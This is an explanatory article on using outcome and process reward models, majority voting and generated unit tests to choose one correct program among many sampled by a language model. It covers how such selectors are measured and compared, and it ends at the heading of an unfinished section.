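# Process and outcome reward models for choosing among sampled programs

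## Choosing one program from many samples

Large language models write programs by random sampling, so the same request can produce a different program each time. On moderately difficult problems, some of those programs work and others fail. A common way to get better results is to sample many programs for one problem and return only one. This is a form of *test-time scaling*, which means spending more computation when a model answers instead of during its training. According to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), the approach succeeds when the samples include at least one correct answer and that answer is selected. The selection is often made by a reward model, a neural network that scores another model's output. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) gives one score to a finished program. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores the program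 step by step and combines the scores.

Suppose a model is asked to write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list of integers, or None if there is no such value. The problem statement includes one example, the list [4, 1, 9], whose answer is 4. The model writes eight programs.

| Program | Method | 4, 1, 9 | 5, 5, 3 | −4, −2 | 7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
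| A | Drop duplicates, sort, take the next-to-last value if there is one | 4 | 3 | −4 | None |
| B | Go through the list once, keeping the two largest distinct values | 4 | 3 | −4 | None |
| C | Delete every copy of the maximum, take the maximum of what is left, if anything | 4 | 3 | −4 | None |
| D | Sort, take the next-to-last element | 4 | 5 | −4 | crash |
| E | Delete one copy of the maximum, take the maximum of the rest | 4 | 5 | −4 | crash |
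| F | Like B, but with both running values starting at 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| G | Like A, without the check for short lists | 4 | 3 | −4 | crash |
| H | Drop duplicates, sort, take the second value from the front | 4 | 5 | −2 | crash |

Programs A, B and C are correct. All eight programs pass the example in the problem statement, so that example doesn't help decide which one to return.

Each of the eight programs is a *candidate*, one of the N programs sampled for the same problem. A *selector* is any rule for picking one candidate, whether by running tests, voting or comparing learned scores. Three of the eight candidates are correct, so a selector that picks at random has a 37.5% chance of returning a correct program. This chance is called *pass@1*. More generally, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k candidates drawn at random is correct. Of the 28 possible pairs, 10 contain two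 wrong programs, so pass@2 is 18/28, or about 64%. Only five programs are wrong, so any six must include a correct one and pass@6 is 100%.

*Best-of-N*, the standard way to use a scorer, samples N candidates, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. Only the top place matters, so a scorer that puts B first and misorders the other seven does as well on this problem as one that ranks all eight perfectly. A selector can also do worse than chance. For example, one that gave shorter code higher scores would probably return D, which fits on a single line and is wrong.

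A perfect selector would return a correct program whenever the candidates include one. Its success rate, the *oracle ceiling*, equals pass@N. The ceiling is 100% on the problem above and zero on a second problem where all eight candidates fail. Across the two problems together, random choice succeeds 18.75% of the time and perfect selection 50%, so a selector can gain at most about 31 percentage points over random choice. Training can improve random choice while lowering the ceiling. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, tracked a model through 100 passes over its training data. Its accuracy with one guess kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then dropped sharply, because the model had become overconfident and its guesses too similar.

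Best-of-N is a strong baseline. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) compared it with 66 published techniques for making generated code more readable, faster or more secure. Only one clearly beat it on the quality that technique was meant to improve, and about one would be expected to do so by chance. But best-of-N depends on a good scorer. Kadam's ranker relied on a static analyser, a tool that flags suspicious code without running it, and for two of the models, the chosen programs passed fewer hidden tests (those kept back for grading) as the number of samples grew.

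### Voting on answers and voting on programs

For math problems, a program can select an answer without a trained selector by sampling many solutions and returning the most common final answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, tested this majority voting on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with 96 solutions per problem. It reduced their fine-tuned model's error rate from 41.1% with a single answer to 22.3%. Uesato and colleagues noted that voting depends on exact string matching, which works on GSM8K because every answer is an integer, so solutions that reach the same answer by different routes end in the same string.

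Programs have no such final string. A, B and C are all correct but have almost no lines in common, so a vote on the text gives each of the eight candidates one vote. Even two copies of the same program would split the vote if one of them used different variable names. Correct programs share their behavior, and finding that behavior requires running them. On the four lists in the table, the correct programs A, B and C give identical outputs and form the largest group. D and E match each other, and F, G and H each match no other program.

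Unlike the mathematical version, this form of voting needs inputs on which to run the programs. All eight programs agree on the list 4, 1, 9, so voting on that input is useless. Separating them takes a list with a repeated maximum, a list of negative numbers and a list with one element, and a person or an automated method has to come up with those cases. The vote also fails when the largest group is wrong, as it would have been if the model had taken D's shortcut in four of its eight attempts.

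### Outcome and process reward models

A learned scorer can rank candidates without running anything. Here is program F in full:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    first = second = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > first:
            first, second = x, first
        elif first > x > second:
            second = x
    return second
```

An ORM takes in the problem statement and all eight lines of F and returns one number, say 0.4, its estimate of the chance that F is correct. It learns from finished programs, each with a single label such as pass or fail. A PRM returns a number for each step, which can be a line, a function, a sentence of reasoning or an agent's action, depending on the model. If each line is a step, a good PRM would score the first line of F high and the second low, because starting from 0 breaks the function on negative numbers. An aggregation rule, such as taking the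 lowest step score, then reduces these numbers to one score for comparing F with the other seven programs.

An ORM takes the full chain of reasoning as input and can use all of it, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) stress in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, though its name may suggest that it looks only at the end of a solution. It differs from a PRM in the label it learned from and the single overall score it gives. Some early ORMs also made predictions partway through a solution. The default model of Cobbe and colleagues made one after every token (a word or fragment of a word), and the model of Uesato and colleagues made one after every step. Both still count as ORMs because every prediction had the same training target, which was whether the final answer was correct.

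An ORM's score for line two of a program estimates whether the program will end up correct, while the score from a PRM trained on labels that mark mistakes estimates whether the program is correct so far. The two scores can differ because a later line may repair an earlier mistake.

Either kind of model can be *discriminative* or *generative*. A discriminative scorer outputs its number directly. For an ORM, write s for the score, between 0 and 1, and y for the label, 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for a wrong one. Training minimises the loss

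−(y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)),

which punishes confident mistakes hardest. Using natural logarithms, a score of 0.4 for the faulty program F costs 0.51, and a score of 0.9 would cost 2.30. In the discriminative PRMs that Lee and colleagues describe, the same loss applies at each step up to the first wrong one, and training averages over those steps.

A generative scorer writes out a check of the candidate and ends with a verdict, "Yes" or "No". The score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to those two words at that point:

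score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

A generative PRM writes a verdict on each step, stops at the first step it judges incorrect, and then gives an overall "Yes" or "No". To get training examples, Lee and colleagues had a larger model write checks and kept only those whose verdicts matched the known labels. Because the written check varies from one run to the next, they sampled 10 or 16 checks per candidate and averaged the scores. This takes more computation than discriminative scoring. With ten checks for each of eight candidates, a generative scorer writes eighty checks, while a discriminative scorer needs eight passes through the network.

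### Origins in mathematics

The case for both kinds of model began with school mathematics. Cobbe and colleagues, at OpenAI, built GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, which they called a verifier, to predict the mark. At test time the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem, and the top one became the answer. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions ranked, up to about 400, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wide enough search turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

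Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether labeling the steps helps. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Steps before the mistake were labeled correct, and the mistake and all later steps were labeled incorrect. The two kinds of label led to similar error rates on final answers, 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. The PRM was also slightly better at selecting solutions with sound reasoning. Among selected solutions with the right answer, 4.4% contained a faulty step with the ORM, compared with 3.5% with the PRM and 11.4% with plain voting.

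This comparison did not cleanly separate the two kinds of reward model. The PRM started from the ORM's trained weights, so it had already learned from outcome labels. The ORM had also learned something like step-checking, since its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom produces the right answer. They also used both models' scores as weights in a vote over final answers, which did about one percentage point better than taking the top-scoring solution. A similar vote over programs would require running them, because they have no final answer to match.

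About six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) published the result that made PRMs popular, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They used MATH, a much harder set of problems, and collected about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions. Their PRM scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Choosing the highest-scoring solution solved 78.2% of 500 test problems and beat both the ORM and majority voting at every number of samples, by a margin that grew with more samples.

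The ORM in that comparison had learned from a different and much larger set of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers and the competing models trained on identical solutions. The models trained on step labels again did better. Lightman and colleagues explain that step labels make *credit assignment* easier, which means working out which part of a failed solution caused the failure. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so the label "wrong" carries little information, whereas a step label gives the error's location. They explain the earlier near-tie by saying that a small number of step labels is worth about as much as a large number of outcome labels, and that the advantage appears once there are many step labels.

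All three studies were about mathematics, and Lightman and colleagues said they did not know how far their result would carry beyond it. When Lee and colleagues trained all four combinations under one protocol, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM on mathematics, as expected, but across 14 subjects of multiple-choice questions the two performed equally well and the generative ORM did best. Lee and colleagues attribute this to noise in automatically produced step labels and to errors that accumulate when a model scores a long chain step by step. These results do not settle the question for code, which differs from word problems in at least two relevant ways: tests can check a program directly, and whether a line is right often depends on later lines.

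### The coding benchmarks

Six benchmarks supply most of the evidence on code:

- **HumanEval+** has 164 Python functions to write from a signature and a description, with stronger tests than the original HumanEval.
- **MBPP+** has 378 introductory Python problems, with tests strengthened in the same way.
- **LiveCodeBench** collects contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records each one's release date, so that, as *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) explains, evaluators can restrict a test to problems newer than a model's training data.
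- **BigCodeBench** sets tasks that require calls to many different library functions.
- **CodeContests** compiles algorithmic contest problems with the official judges' inputs and outputs.
- **SWE-bench Verified** has 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects; the model must change the project's code so that tests it never sees will pass.

The strongest current models have little room left to improve on four of the six benchmarks. Kadam's review, from October 2026, treats HumanEval+, MBPP+, SWE-bench Verified and the latest version of LiveCodeBench as useful only for comparison with earlier work. The evaluation company Vals AI has stopped running new models on two of them. The best scores are 97.00% in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and 90.52% in its *LiveCodeBench* (2026). Models have more room to improve on BigCodeBench, where *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review from August,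 puts the best at around 60%, against 97% for people.

The more often a model's first sample is correct, the less a selector can improve its score. If one sample is right 97% of the time, even a perfect selector can add only three percentage points. Weaker models leave more room for improvement. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports pass@1 between 34.1% and 78.0% on HumanEval+ for code models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A selector that helps such a model may add little to a frontier model's score on the same problems.

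SWE-bench Verified also has tests that reject correct code, for example because they expect a function name that the issue never mentions. A selector gets no credit for choosing a correct patch that the tests reject, and the measured oracle ceiling is too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve reliably and found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them.

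OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. This memorisation inflates pass@1, but it has less effect on comparisons between selectors that choose from the same candidates. Lightman and colleagues made that argument about MATH, whose problems circulate online. The argument is weaker when the scorer is built from a model that has seen the fixes, because recognising a memorised patch is a different skill from judging a new one.

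## How to measure whether a selector works

A selector's benchmark score depends partly on the programs it chooses from, so a fair measure has to separate the selector's contribution from that of the model that wrote them.

### Best-of-k and the recovered share

The obvious test is to sample k candidates per problem, return the top one and count successes. The result then depends on which k candidates happened to turn up. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, use a steadier estimate. They sample n candidates, rank them all once, and compute the chance that a random draw of k from the n would have a correct program on top. Count ranks from 0 for the best candidate, let cᵢ be 1 if the candidate at rank i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. Then

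best-of-k = Σ C(n − i − 1, k − 1) · cᵢ / C(n, k),

with the sum running from i = 0 to i = n − k. The coefficient counts the draws in which candidate i comes out on top, which happens only when the other k − 1 members all rank below it.

Suppose a scorer ranks four candidates right, wrong, right, wrong, and k = 2. There are six possible pairs. The top candidate wins three of them, the second wins two and the third wins one. The first and third are correct, so best-of-2 is (3 + 1)/6 = 4/6. A random pick succeeds half the time, so pass@1 is 1/2. Only one of the six pairs contains two wrong programs, so pass@2, the oracle ceiling, is 5/6. The selector gained 1/6 where a perfect one would have gained 1/3, so it recovered half of the available gap. In general,

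recovered share = (best-of-k − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1).

The recovered share is 1 for a perfect selector, 0 for a random one, and negative for one that does worse than chance. For example, if a selector ranks four programs from best to worst and they turn out to be wrong, right, wrong, and right, its best-of-2 accuracy is 2/6 and its recovered share is −1/2.

A gain in points is hard to interpret without the ceiling. Orlanski and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter ORM on four benchmarks, with k = 64. Their full test suite provides the ceiling, because a program counts as correct when it passes every test. The gains in the table are relative to a different baseline, a vote for the most common program text.

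| Benchmark | Vote | ORM | Ceiling | Gain in points | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 2.55% | 6.34% | 20.69% | +3.79 | 21% |
| GSM8K, answered with programs | 83.28% | 87.05% | 97.96% | +3.77 | 26% |
| MBPP | 66.36% | 69.70% | 90.04% | +3.34 | 14% |
| HumanEval | 84.21% | 81.37% | 95.97% | −2.84 | −24% |

The first three gains look alike, but the ORM closed almost twice as much of the gap on GSM8K as on MBPP.

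The recovered share also depends on k, so it is only comparable between selectors given the same number of candidates. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. With more samples, majority voting levels off near 43%, while the ceiling rises to 98%. Voting ends up recovering less than a quarter of the gap, and its share shrinks with every extra sample even though its accuracy holds steady.

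### How many problems a difference rests on

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FunPRM*, a study of a PRM that scores programs function by function, compare selectors on 131 LiveCodeBench problems. One problem is worth 0.76 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, which gives a success rate p on n problems a standard error of

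√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.8 and n = 131 this is 3.5 points, so a 95% interval reaches about seven points in each direction.

Even that interval is too narrow on small benchmarks. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks of 100 questions and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives an error of zero when every answer is correct, as happened for every selector on the 31 easy problems in the FunPRM comparison. For that result, the Wilson interval, one of the replacements that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, would put the true rate between 89% and 100%.

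Comparing two selectors is easier than measuring one, provided they choose from the same candidates. When all the candidates for a problem are right, or all are wrong, both selectors get the same result, and the problem contributes nothing to the difference between them. Only the disagreements matter. Let a be the number of problems that selector A gets right and B gets wrong, and b the reverse. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, so the test statistic is

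z = (a − b)/√(a + b),

and a value beyond about 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that this old sign test agrees closely with the other standard methods.

Suppose that, out of 131 problems, selector A gets five right that B gets wrong, and B gets three right that A gets wrong. A leads by 1.5 points, but z is only 0.71, and eight coin tosses split at least that unevenly 73% of the time. With one answer per problem, the smallest lead that can be significant at the 5% level is six problems, or 4.6 points, and only if every disagreement favors the same selector. FunPRM's overall lead over an ORM on these problems is two problems.

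Averaging over many sets of candidates makes smaller differences detectable. For two typical models near 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang puts the smallest significant difference at 11 points for an unpaired comparison and 8 for a paired one. Pairing and averaging together reduce it to 2–4 points.

Averaging over candidates doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of problems, and a learned scorer adds noise from the random seed of its training run. Orlanski and colleagues trained each ORM with six seeds. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, best-of-64 varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.5 points, depending on the benchmark, which is as large as some published gains. Researchers who train each scorer only once therefore can't tell a better method from a luckier run. Training with several seeds still doesn't measure the noise from the choice of problems. The best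 configuration in that study scored 18.06% on CodeContests, with a 95% interval across seeds of 17.67% to 18.45%. The test set has about 165 problems, so the standard error from sampling problems could be up to 3 points, several times the width of that interval.

A single average can also hide opposite effects on easier and harder problems. One baseline in the FunPRM comparison picks the program that the model wrote with the most confidence. It gained 2.4 points on the 61 hard problems and lost 3.2 on the 39 medium ones, for an overall gain of 0.2. Reporting results by difficulty reveals these effects, but the groups are small, so one medium problem changes that group's score by 2.6 points.

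### Separation and calibration

Two other measures take in all the scores and not just the highest.

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines the *area under the curve* (AUC) as the chance that a randomly chosen correct candidate outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If four candidates, ranked from highest score to lowest, are correct, wrong, correct and wrong, then the correct candidate scores higher in three of the four correct–wrong pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A random scorer gets 0.5 on average.

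Most studies pool candidates from all problems when computing AUC, which can make a scorer look better at selection than it is. For example, a scorer might give 0.9 to every candidate on an easy problem, where seven of eight are correct, and 0.1 to every candidate on a hard one, where one of eight is correct. Its pooled AUC would be 0.875, but its choice within each problem would be random. Iyengar found this effect in one scorer of coding agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified, which had an AUC of 0.79 when pooled and 0.75 within tasks.

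*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how closely scores match the chance of being correct, so that a score of 0.7 should mean a 70% chance. To compute it, sort the candidates by score into bins, usually ten, and find the gap in each bin between the average score and the fraction of candidates that are correct. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of candidates in each bin. If 50 candidates score 0.9 and 30 of them are correct, while another 50 score 0.2 and 10 are correct, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, and the ECE is 0.15. Calibration does not directly determine how well a scorer selects. Halving every score changes the ECE but not the ranking, and a scorer that gives every candidate the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but provides no basis for choosing among them.

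Both measures matter when a scorer is also used for another purpose, such as providing rewards for reinforcement learning, in which training makes a model's high-scoring attempts more likely. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two scorers of coding agents' work on SWE-bench Verified. As selectors they were practically equal. Scorer A improved the success rate by 4.7 points and scorer B by 4.5, a difference of one problem in 500. But A's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. The agent improved smoothly when trained with rewards from A, while training with rewards from B became unstable and collapsed.

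Shum and colleagues explain that selection uses only the top score for each problem, while reinforcement learning uses every score. Whenever a wrong attempt outscores a right one, the rewards push the agent toward the wrong one. An AUC lower by 0.095 means this happens in nine or ten more of every hundred pairs of one right and one wrong attempt.

The experiment is good evidence that selection gains don't predict how well a scorer works as a reward, but weaker evidence about the cause. B had both worse AUC and worse calibration than A, and the two scorers were trained on different data. A's training data had two successes per failure and came from several sources, while B's had four failures per success and came from one source. The AUC was also pooled across problems, so some of A's lead may come from recognising easy ones.

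### Why more candidates can make the choice worse

A selector with a high AUC can still fail because of rare, large scoring errors. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct and score 0.90, 49% are wrong and score 0.30, and 1% are wrong and score 0.99. The AUC is 0.98. Best-of-N succeeds only if the sample contains at least one correct program and no wrong program that scores 0.99, which has probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.49ᴺ.

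| Candidates (N) | 1 | 6 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N success | 50% | 93% | 53% | 28% |

One incorrect program with an inflated score is enough to make the selector choose wrongly, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one. Iyengar proves more generally that as N grows, the success rate of best-of-N approaches the share of correct programs among those scoring at the very top of the range, which is zero in this example.

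This fits the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond about 400 solutions, and that Shum and colleagues saw with far fewer candidates. Some of Shum and colleagues' scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples got worse as the number of candidates rose towards 32, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally kept improving. They attribute the decline to unfamiliar attempts, which are more likely to appear in a larger sample and which a poorly trained scorer may rate far too highly.

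*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes earlier theoretical work in which best-of-N can stop improving as N grows, and rejection sampling eases the problem. Rejection sampling accepts or rejects candidates instead of taking the one with the highest score. A simple version accepts every candidate above a threshold and picks one of them at random. With a threshold of 0.8, the scorer in the example climbs to 98% and stays there. But a threshold can reject every candidate. When Iyengar applied a threshold of 0.5 to a single patch per task on SWE-bench Verified, the success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the rule rejected correct patches and left nothing else to submit.

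### Finding the faulty step

PRMs can also be tested on whether they find the mistake in a solution. In ProcessBench, a benchmark of worked mathematical solutions, a model must identify the first faulty step or declare that every step is correct. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains that the benchmark computes accuracy separately on flawed solutions (a) and correct ones (b), then takes the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which lowers the score of a model that does well on only one group. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats finding mistakes as a separate test from best-of-N and reports results for both.

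A PRM can score well at finding faults and still select a wrong program. Suppose a PRM checks the eight programs for the second-largest value. It approves the correct programs, A, B and C, and finds the faults in E, F, G and H, but misses the one in D. Its accuracy is 100% on the correct programs and 80% on the wrong ones, for a harmonic mean of 89%. If D gets the highest score, best-of-8 returns D and fails.

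ProcessBench gives credit for finding the exact line at fault, but selection only requires ranking the wrong program below a correct one, and a scorer can do that while blaming the wrong line. Code adds another difficulty because some faults are omissions. Program G fails because it lacks a check for short lists, and none of its lines is wrong.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests models on the records of tool-using agents, found that models with higher accuracy on single steps usually had higher accuracy on whole trajectories too, though some models with similar trajectory accuracy differed markedly on steps. A PRM that judges steps well is therefore worth trying as a selector, but a best-of-k test is still needed to show whether it works.

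### A checklist for published comparisons

- Did all the selectors choose from the same candidates? A method that also changes the prompt may owe its gain to better programs.
- Did the scorers start from the same base model? In the study by Orlanski and colleagues, moving from a 500-million-parameter ORM to a 1.5-billion-parameter one added between 1.0 and 3.7 points with no change of method.
- Did the scorers learn from the same training problems, and from similar numbers of examples? SWE-RM's final scorer trained on about 100,000 trajectories and one of its rivals on 2,636, so their scores compare the data as much as the design.
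- Does the paper report pass@1 and the oracle ceiling for the same number of candidates?
- Could any selector run tests? On MBPP, discarding programs that failed a single test raised the simple vote from 66% to 76%, a bigger gain than the 1.5-billion-parameter ORM achieved without tests.

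## What running tests settles, and what it leaves

A selector can run a program as well as judge it by reading, whereas in most other subjects where researchers compare ORMs with PRMs, it can only read the solution. A test pairs an input with an expected output. If the test is right, a program that fails it is wrong, but a program that passes may still fail on another input. A learned score is therefore worth computing only if it improves the choice among programs that pass the available tests.

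### Five ways to check a program

The table lists the main checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What it requires | What a failure proves | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | The program alone | The program cannot run | Everything about its behavior |
| Public tests | Examples from the problem statement | The program is wrong | All other inputs |
| Generated tests | A model that writes inputs and expected outputs | The program or the test is wrong | All other inputs, and whether the test is right |
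| Agreement on generated inputs | A source of inputs, without expected outputs | Two programs that disagree cannot both be right | Whether programs that agree share a mistake |
| Full hidden suite | The tests kept back for grading | The program is wrong | Inputs outside the suite |

The fourth row assumes that each input has a single right answer, but some contest problems accept more than one. The first two checks would remove none of the eight programs for finding the second-largest value, even though five of them are wrong.

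### Cheap tests before a learned score

Orlanski and colleagues measured the accuracy and speed of several of these checks. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to generate 128 programs for each problem in four Python benchmarks. They trained ORMs of 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters on pairs of correct and incorrect programs for CodeContests and GSM8K problems, then used HumanEval and MBPP to test how well the ORMs worked on unfamiliar problems.

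The team used the ORMs alone and in *staged verification*, which removes candidates with a cheap check and ranks the survivors with a learned score. The cheap checks were a syntax check, a linter (a simple static analyser), the benchmark's first test, and its first ten tests. The baseline was again the vote on program text, with an automatic formatter first evening out the layout. These are the results on CodeContests, with k = 64:

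| Cheap check | Choice among survivors | Best-of-64 | Programs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Vote | 2.55% | 64,778 |
| None | 1.5B ORM | 6.34% | 22.5 |
| Syntax | 1.5B ORM | 6.58% | 25.1 |
| One test | Vote | 15.72% | 131.7 |
| One test | 1.5B ORM | 16.86% | 58.4 |
| Ten tests | Vote | 17.12% | 120.9 |
| Ten tests | 1.5B ORM | 18.06% | 65.8 |
| Full suite | None needed | 20.69% | 2.95 |

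One test followed by a vote beats the ORM alone by more than nine points. Syntax checking adds almost nothing, because few candidates have syntax errors and the ORM already ranks those near the bottom. Ten tests remove over 90% of the candidates, which also leaves the ORM fewer programs to score and so makes that stage faster. At these speeds, the full suite takes about 43 seconds for the 128 candidates of one problem, compared with about two seconds for ten tests plus the ORM.

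The ORM itself adds 0.94 points after ten tests. That exceeds the variation between training seeds but amounts to only one or two test problems. It also roughly doubles the cost. Orlanski and colleagues estimate that, at January 2026 cloud prices, checking 100,000 programs costs $0.69 with ten tests and a vote, $1.30 to $2.40 with staged verification and an ORM, and $28 with the full suite.

The choice of tests mattered little. When random subsets replaced the first few tests, the rate of false passes varied by only 3 to 5 percentage points within a problem, apparently because wrong programs tend to fail on many inputs, not just rare ones. But all of these tests had correct expected outputs and came from the same suite that graded the final choice. The one-test rows better reflect the situation of someone who has only the examples in a problem statement.

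On HumanEval, where the ORM alone does worse than voting, cheap tests did not change the order:

| HumanEval, best-of-64 | No tests | One test | Ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 84.21% | 87.62% | 92.46% |
| 1.5B ORM | 81.37% | 85.98% | 90.05% |

This result depends on which model wrote the programs. With programs from a 3-billion-parameter model, the same ORM beat the vote after ten tests, 91.33% to 89.54%.

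#### The bugs that the ORM missed

Filtering can only help an ORM by removing wrong programs it ranked too high. Programs with syntax errors ranked about 97th out of 128 on average, so removing them changed little. Programs that failed tests ranked 65th on average, in the middle of the list.

Many of these programs looked almost identical to correct ones. A common error was using Python's `/`, which returns a decimal number, where the program needed `//`, which rounds down to a whole number. A subtler version is `int(x/y)`, which matches `x//y` for positive numbers but turns −3/2 into −1 instead of −2. Another common error was removing items from a collection while looping over it, which makes the loop skip elements. That pattern was 22 times as common among wrong programs in the ORM's top 16 as among correct programs.

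Orlanski and colleagues list two patterns with even higher ratios, loops that begin `while len(x)` and arithmetic on large integers, but these are weaker evidence. The first is legitimate Python, and Python's integers do not overflow, so both patterns may be common in wrong programs without causing the errors.

A PRM that scores each line might rank programs with one-character bugs lower, but Orlanski and colleagues did not test one. They left PRMs out because step labels are expensive and because scoring every step takes several passes through the network, which would cancel the speed advantage over running tests. The second reason does not apply to every design. A network that reads from left to right can output a score at each step in a single pass, as the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues did after every token.

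### Tests written by a model

When a problem comes with few tests, a model can write more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, introduced the method that later work usually takes as its baseline. It has four steps:

1. The same model writes many programs and, separately, many tests.
2. The selector runs every program on every test.
3. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group.
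4. Each group's score is its number of programs multiplied by the number of tests they pass, and the selector returns any program from the top group.

Suppose the model writes five tests for a program that finds the second-largest value in a list. Four are correct: [4, 1, 9] gives 4, [5, 5, 3] gives 3, [−4, −2] gives −4, and [7] gives None. The fifth wrongly expects [5, 5, 3] to give 5.

| Group | Tests passed | Score |
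|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| D, E | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| G | 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| F | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| H | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

CodeT returns one of the correct programs despite the wrong test. The group size matters more if the model never generates a test with the one-element list. Then A, B, C, D, E and G all pass three tests, so counting passes gives a six-way tie in which half the programs are wrong. CodeT gives a score of 12 to the group of A, B, C and G and 6 to the group of D and E, so it has a three in four chance of choosing a correct program.

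Chen and colleagues found real cases of this kind. On one HumanEval problem, 61 correct programs passed 218 generated tests, while 30 programs with a mistake at the boundary passed 226, so choosing by the number of tests passed would have selected an incorrect program. With 100 programs per problem, CodeT raised the HumanEval success rate of the strongest model they tried, a 2022 model, from 47.0% to 65.8%.

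*Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CodeRM, which drops the grouping and relies on a large number of tests. A trained 8-billion-parameter model writes 100 tests per problem, each with several inputs, and CodeRM selects the program that passes the most tests. On HumanEval+, this raised Llama3-8B's score from 53.6% to 72.0%, compared with 65.3% for CodeT. The stronger GPT-4o-mini rose from 83.0% to 86.4%, compared with 85.3% for CodeT. Additional tests helped most on hard problems.

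Individually, these tests are unreliable. Ma and colleagues found that a single CodeRM test rejected correct programs 38.6% of the time and accepted wrong ones 11.2% of the time. Combining 100 tests lowered the rate of rejecting correct programs to 22.7% but raised the rate of accepting wrong ones to 16.5%. Single tests from the 8-billion-parameter model were less accurate than those from a 70-billion-parameter model, but 100 tests from the smaller model were more accurate together than 100 from the larger one, perhaps because they were more varied.

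#### When more generated tests help

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when adding tests improves the choice. Their method, CURE, also returns the program that passes the most generated tests. Let p be the chance that a generated test is correct, a the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. Assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. On each test, the correct program's expected lead over the wrong one is

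μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b.

If μ is positive, the chance of choosing the correct program approaches 100% as the number of tests grows. If μ is negative, more tests make the wrong choice more likely. μ is positive exactly when p > b/(1 − a + b).

CURE trains one model by reinforcement learning to write both programs and tests, and derives the reward for tests from this formula. If every correct program passes a test, the test earns one point for each wrong program it rejects. Otherwise, it loses one point for each wrong program it accepts. In an experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, this reward lowered a to 36.5% and b to 9.1%. At those rates, tests help as long as more than about 13% of them are correct. A simpler reward, based only on whether correct programs passed, left a at 42.2% and b at 14.7%.

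Because CURE improves the programs as well as the tests, its overall results don't isolate the effect of selection. Wang and colleagues also tested selection separately, using programs written by other models. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o-mini solved 44.3% of problems in one attempt, 50.7% when choosing among 16 programs with its own tests, and 56.8% with tests from a 4-billion-parameter CURE model. For GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger model, the figures were 68.1%, 73.4% and 74.1%, so CURE's tests improved little on its own.

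### Searching for inputs on which programs disagree

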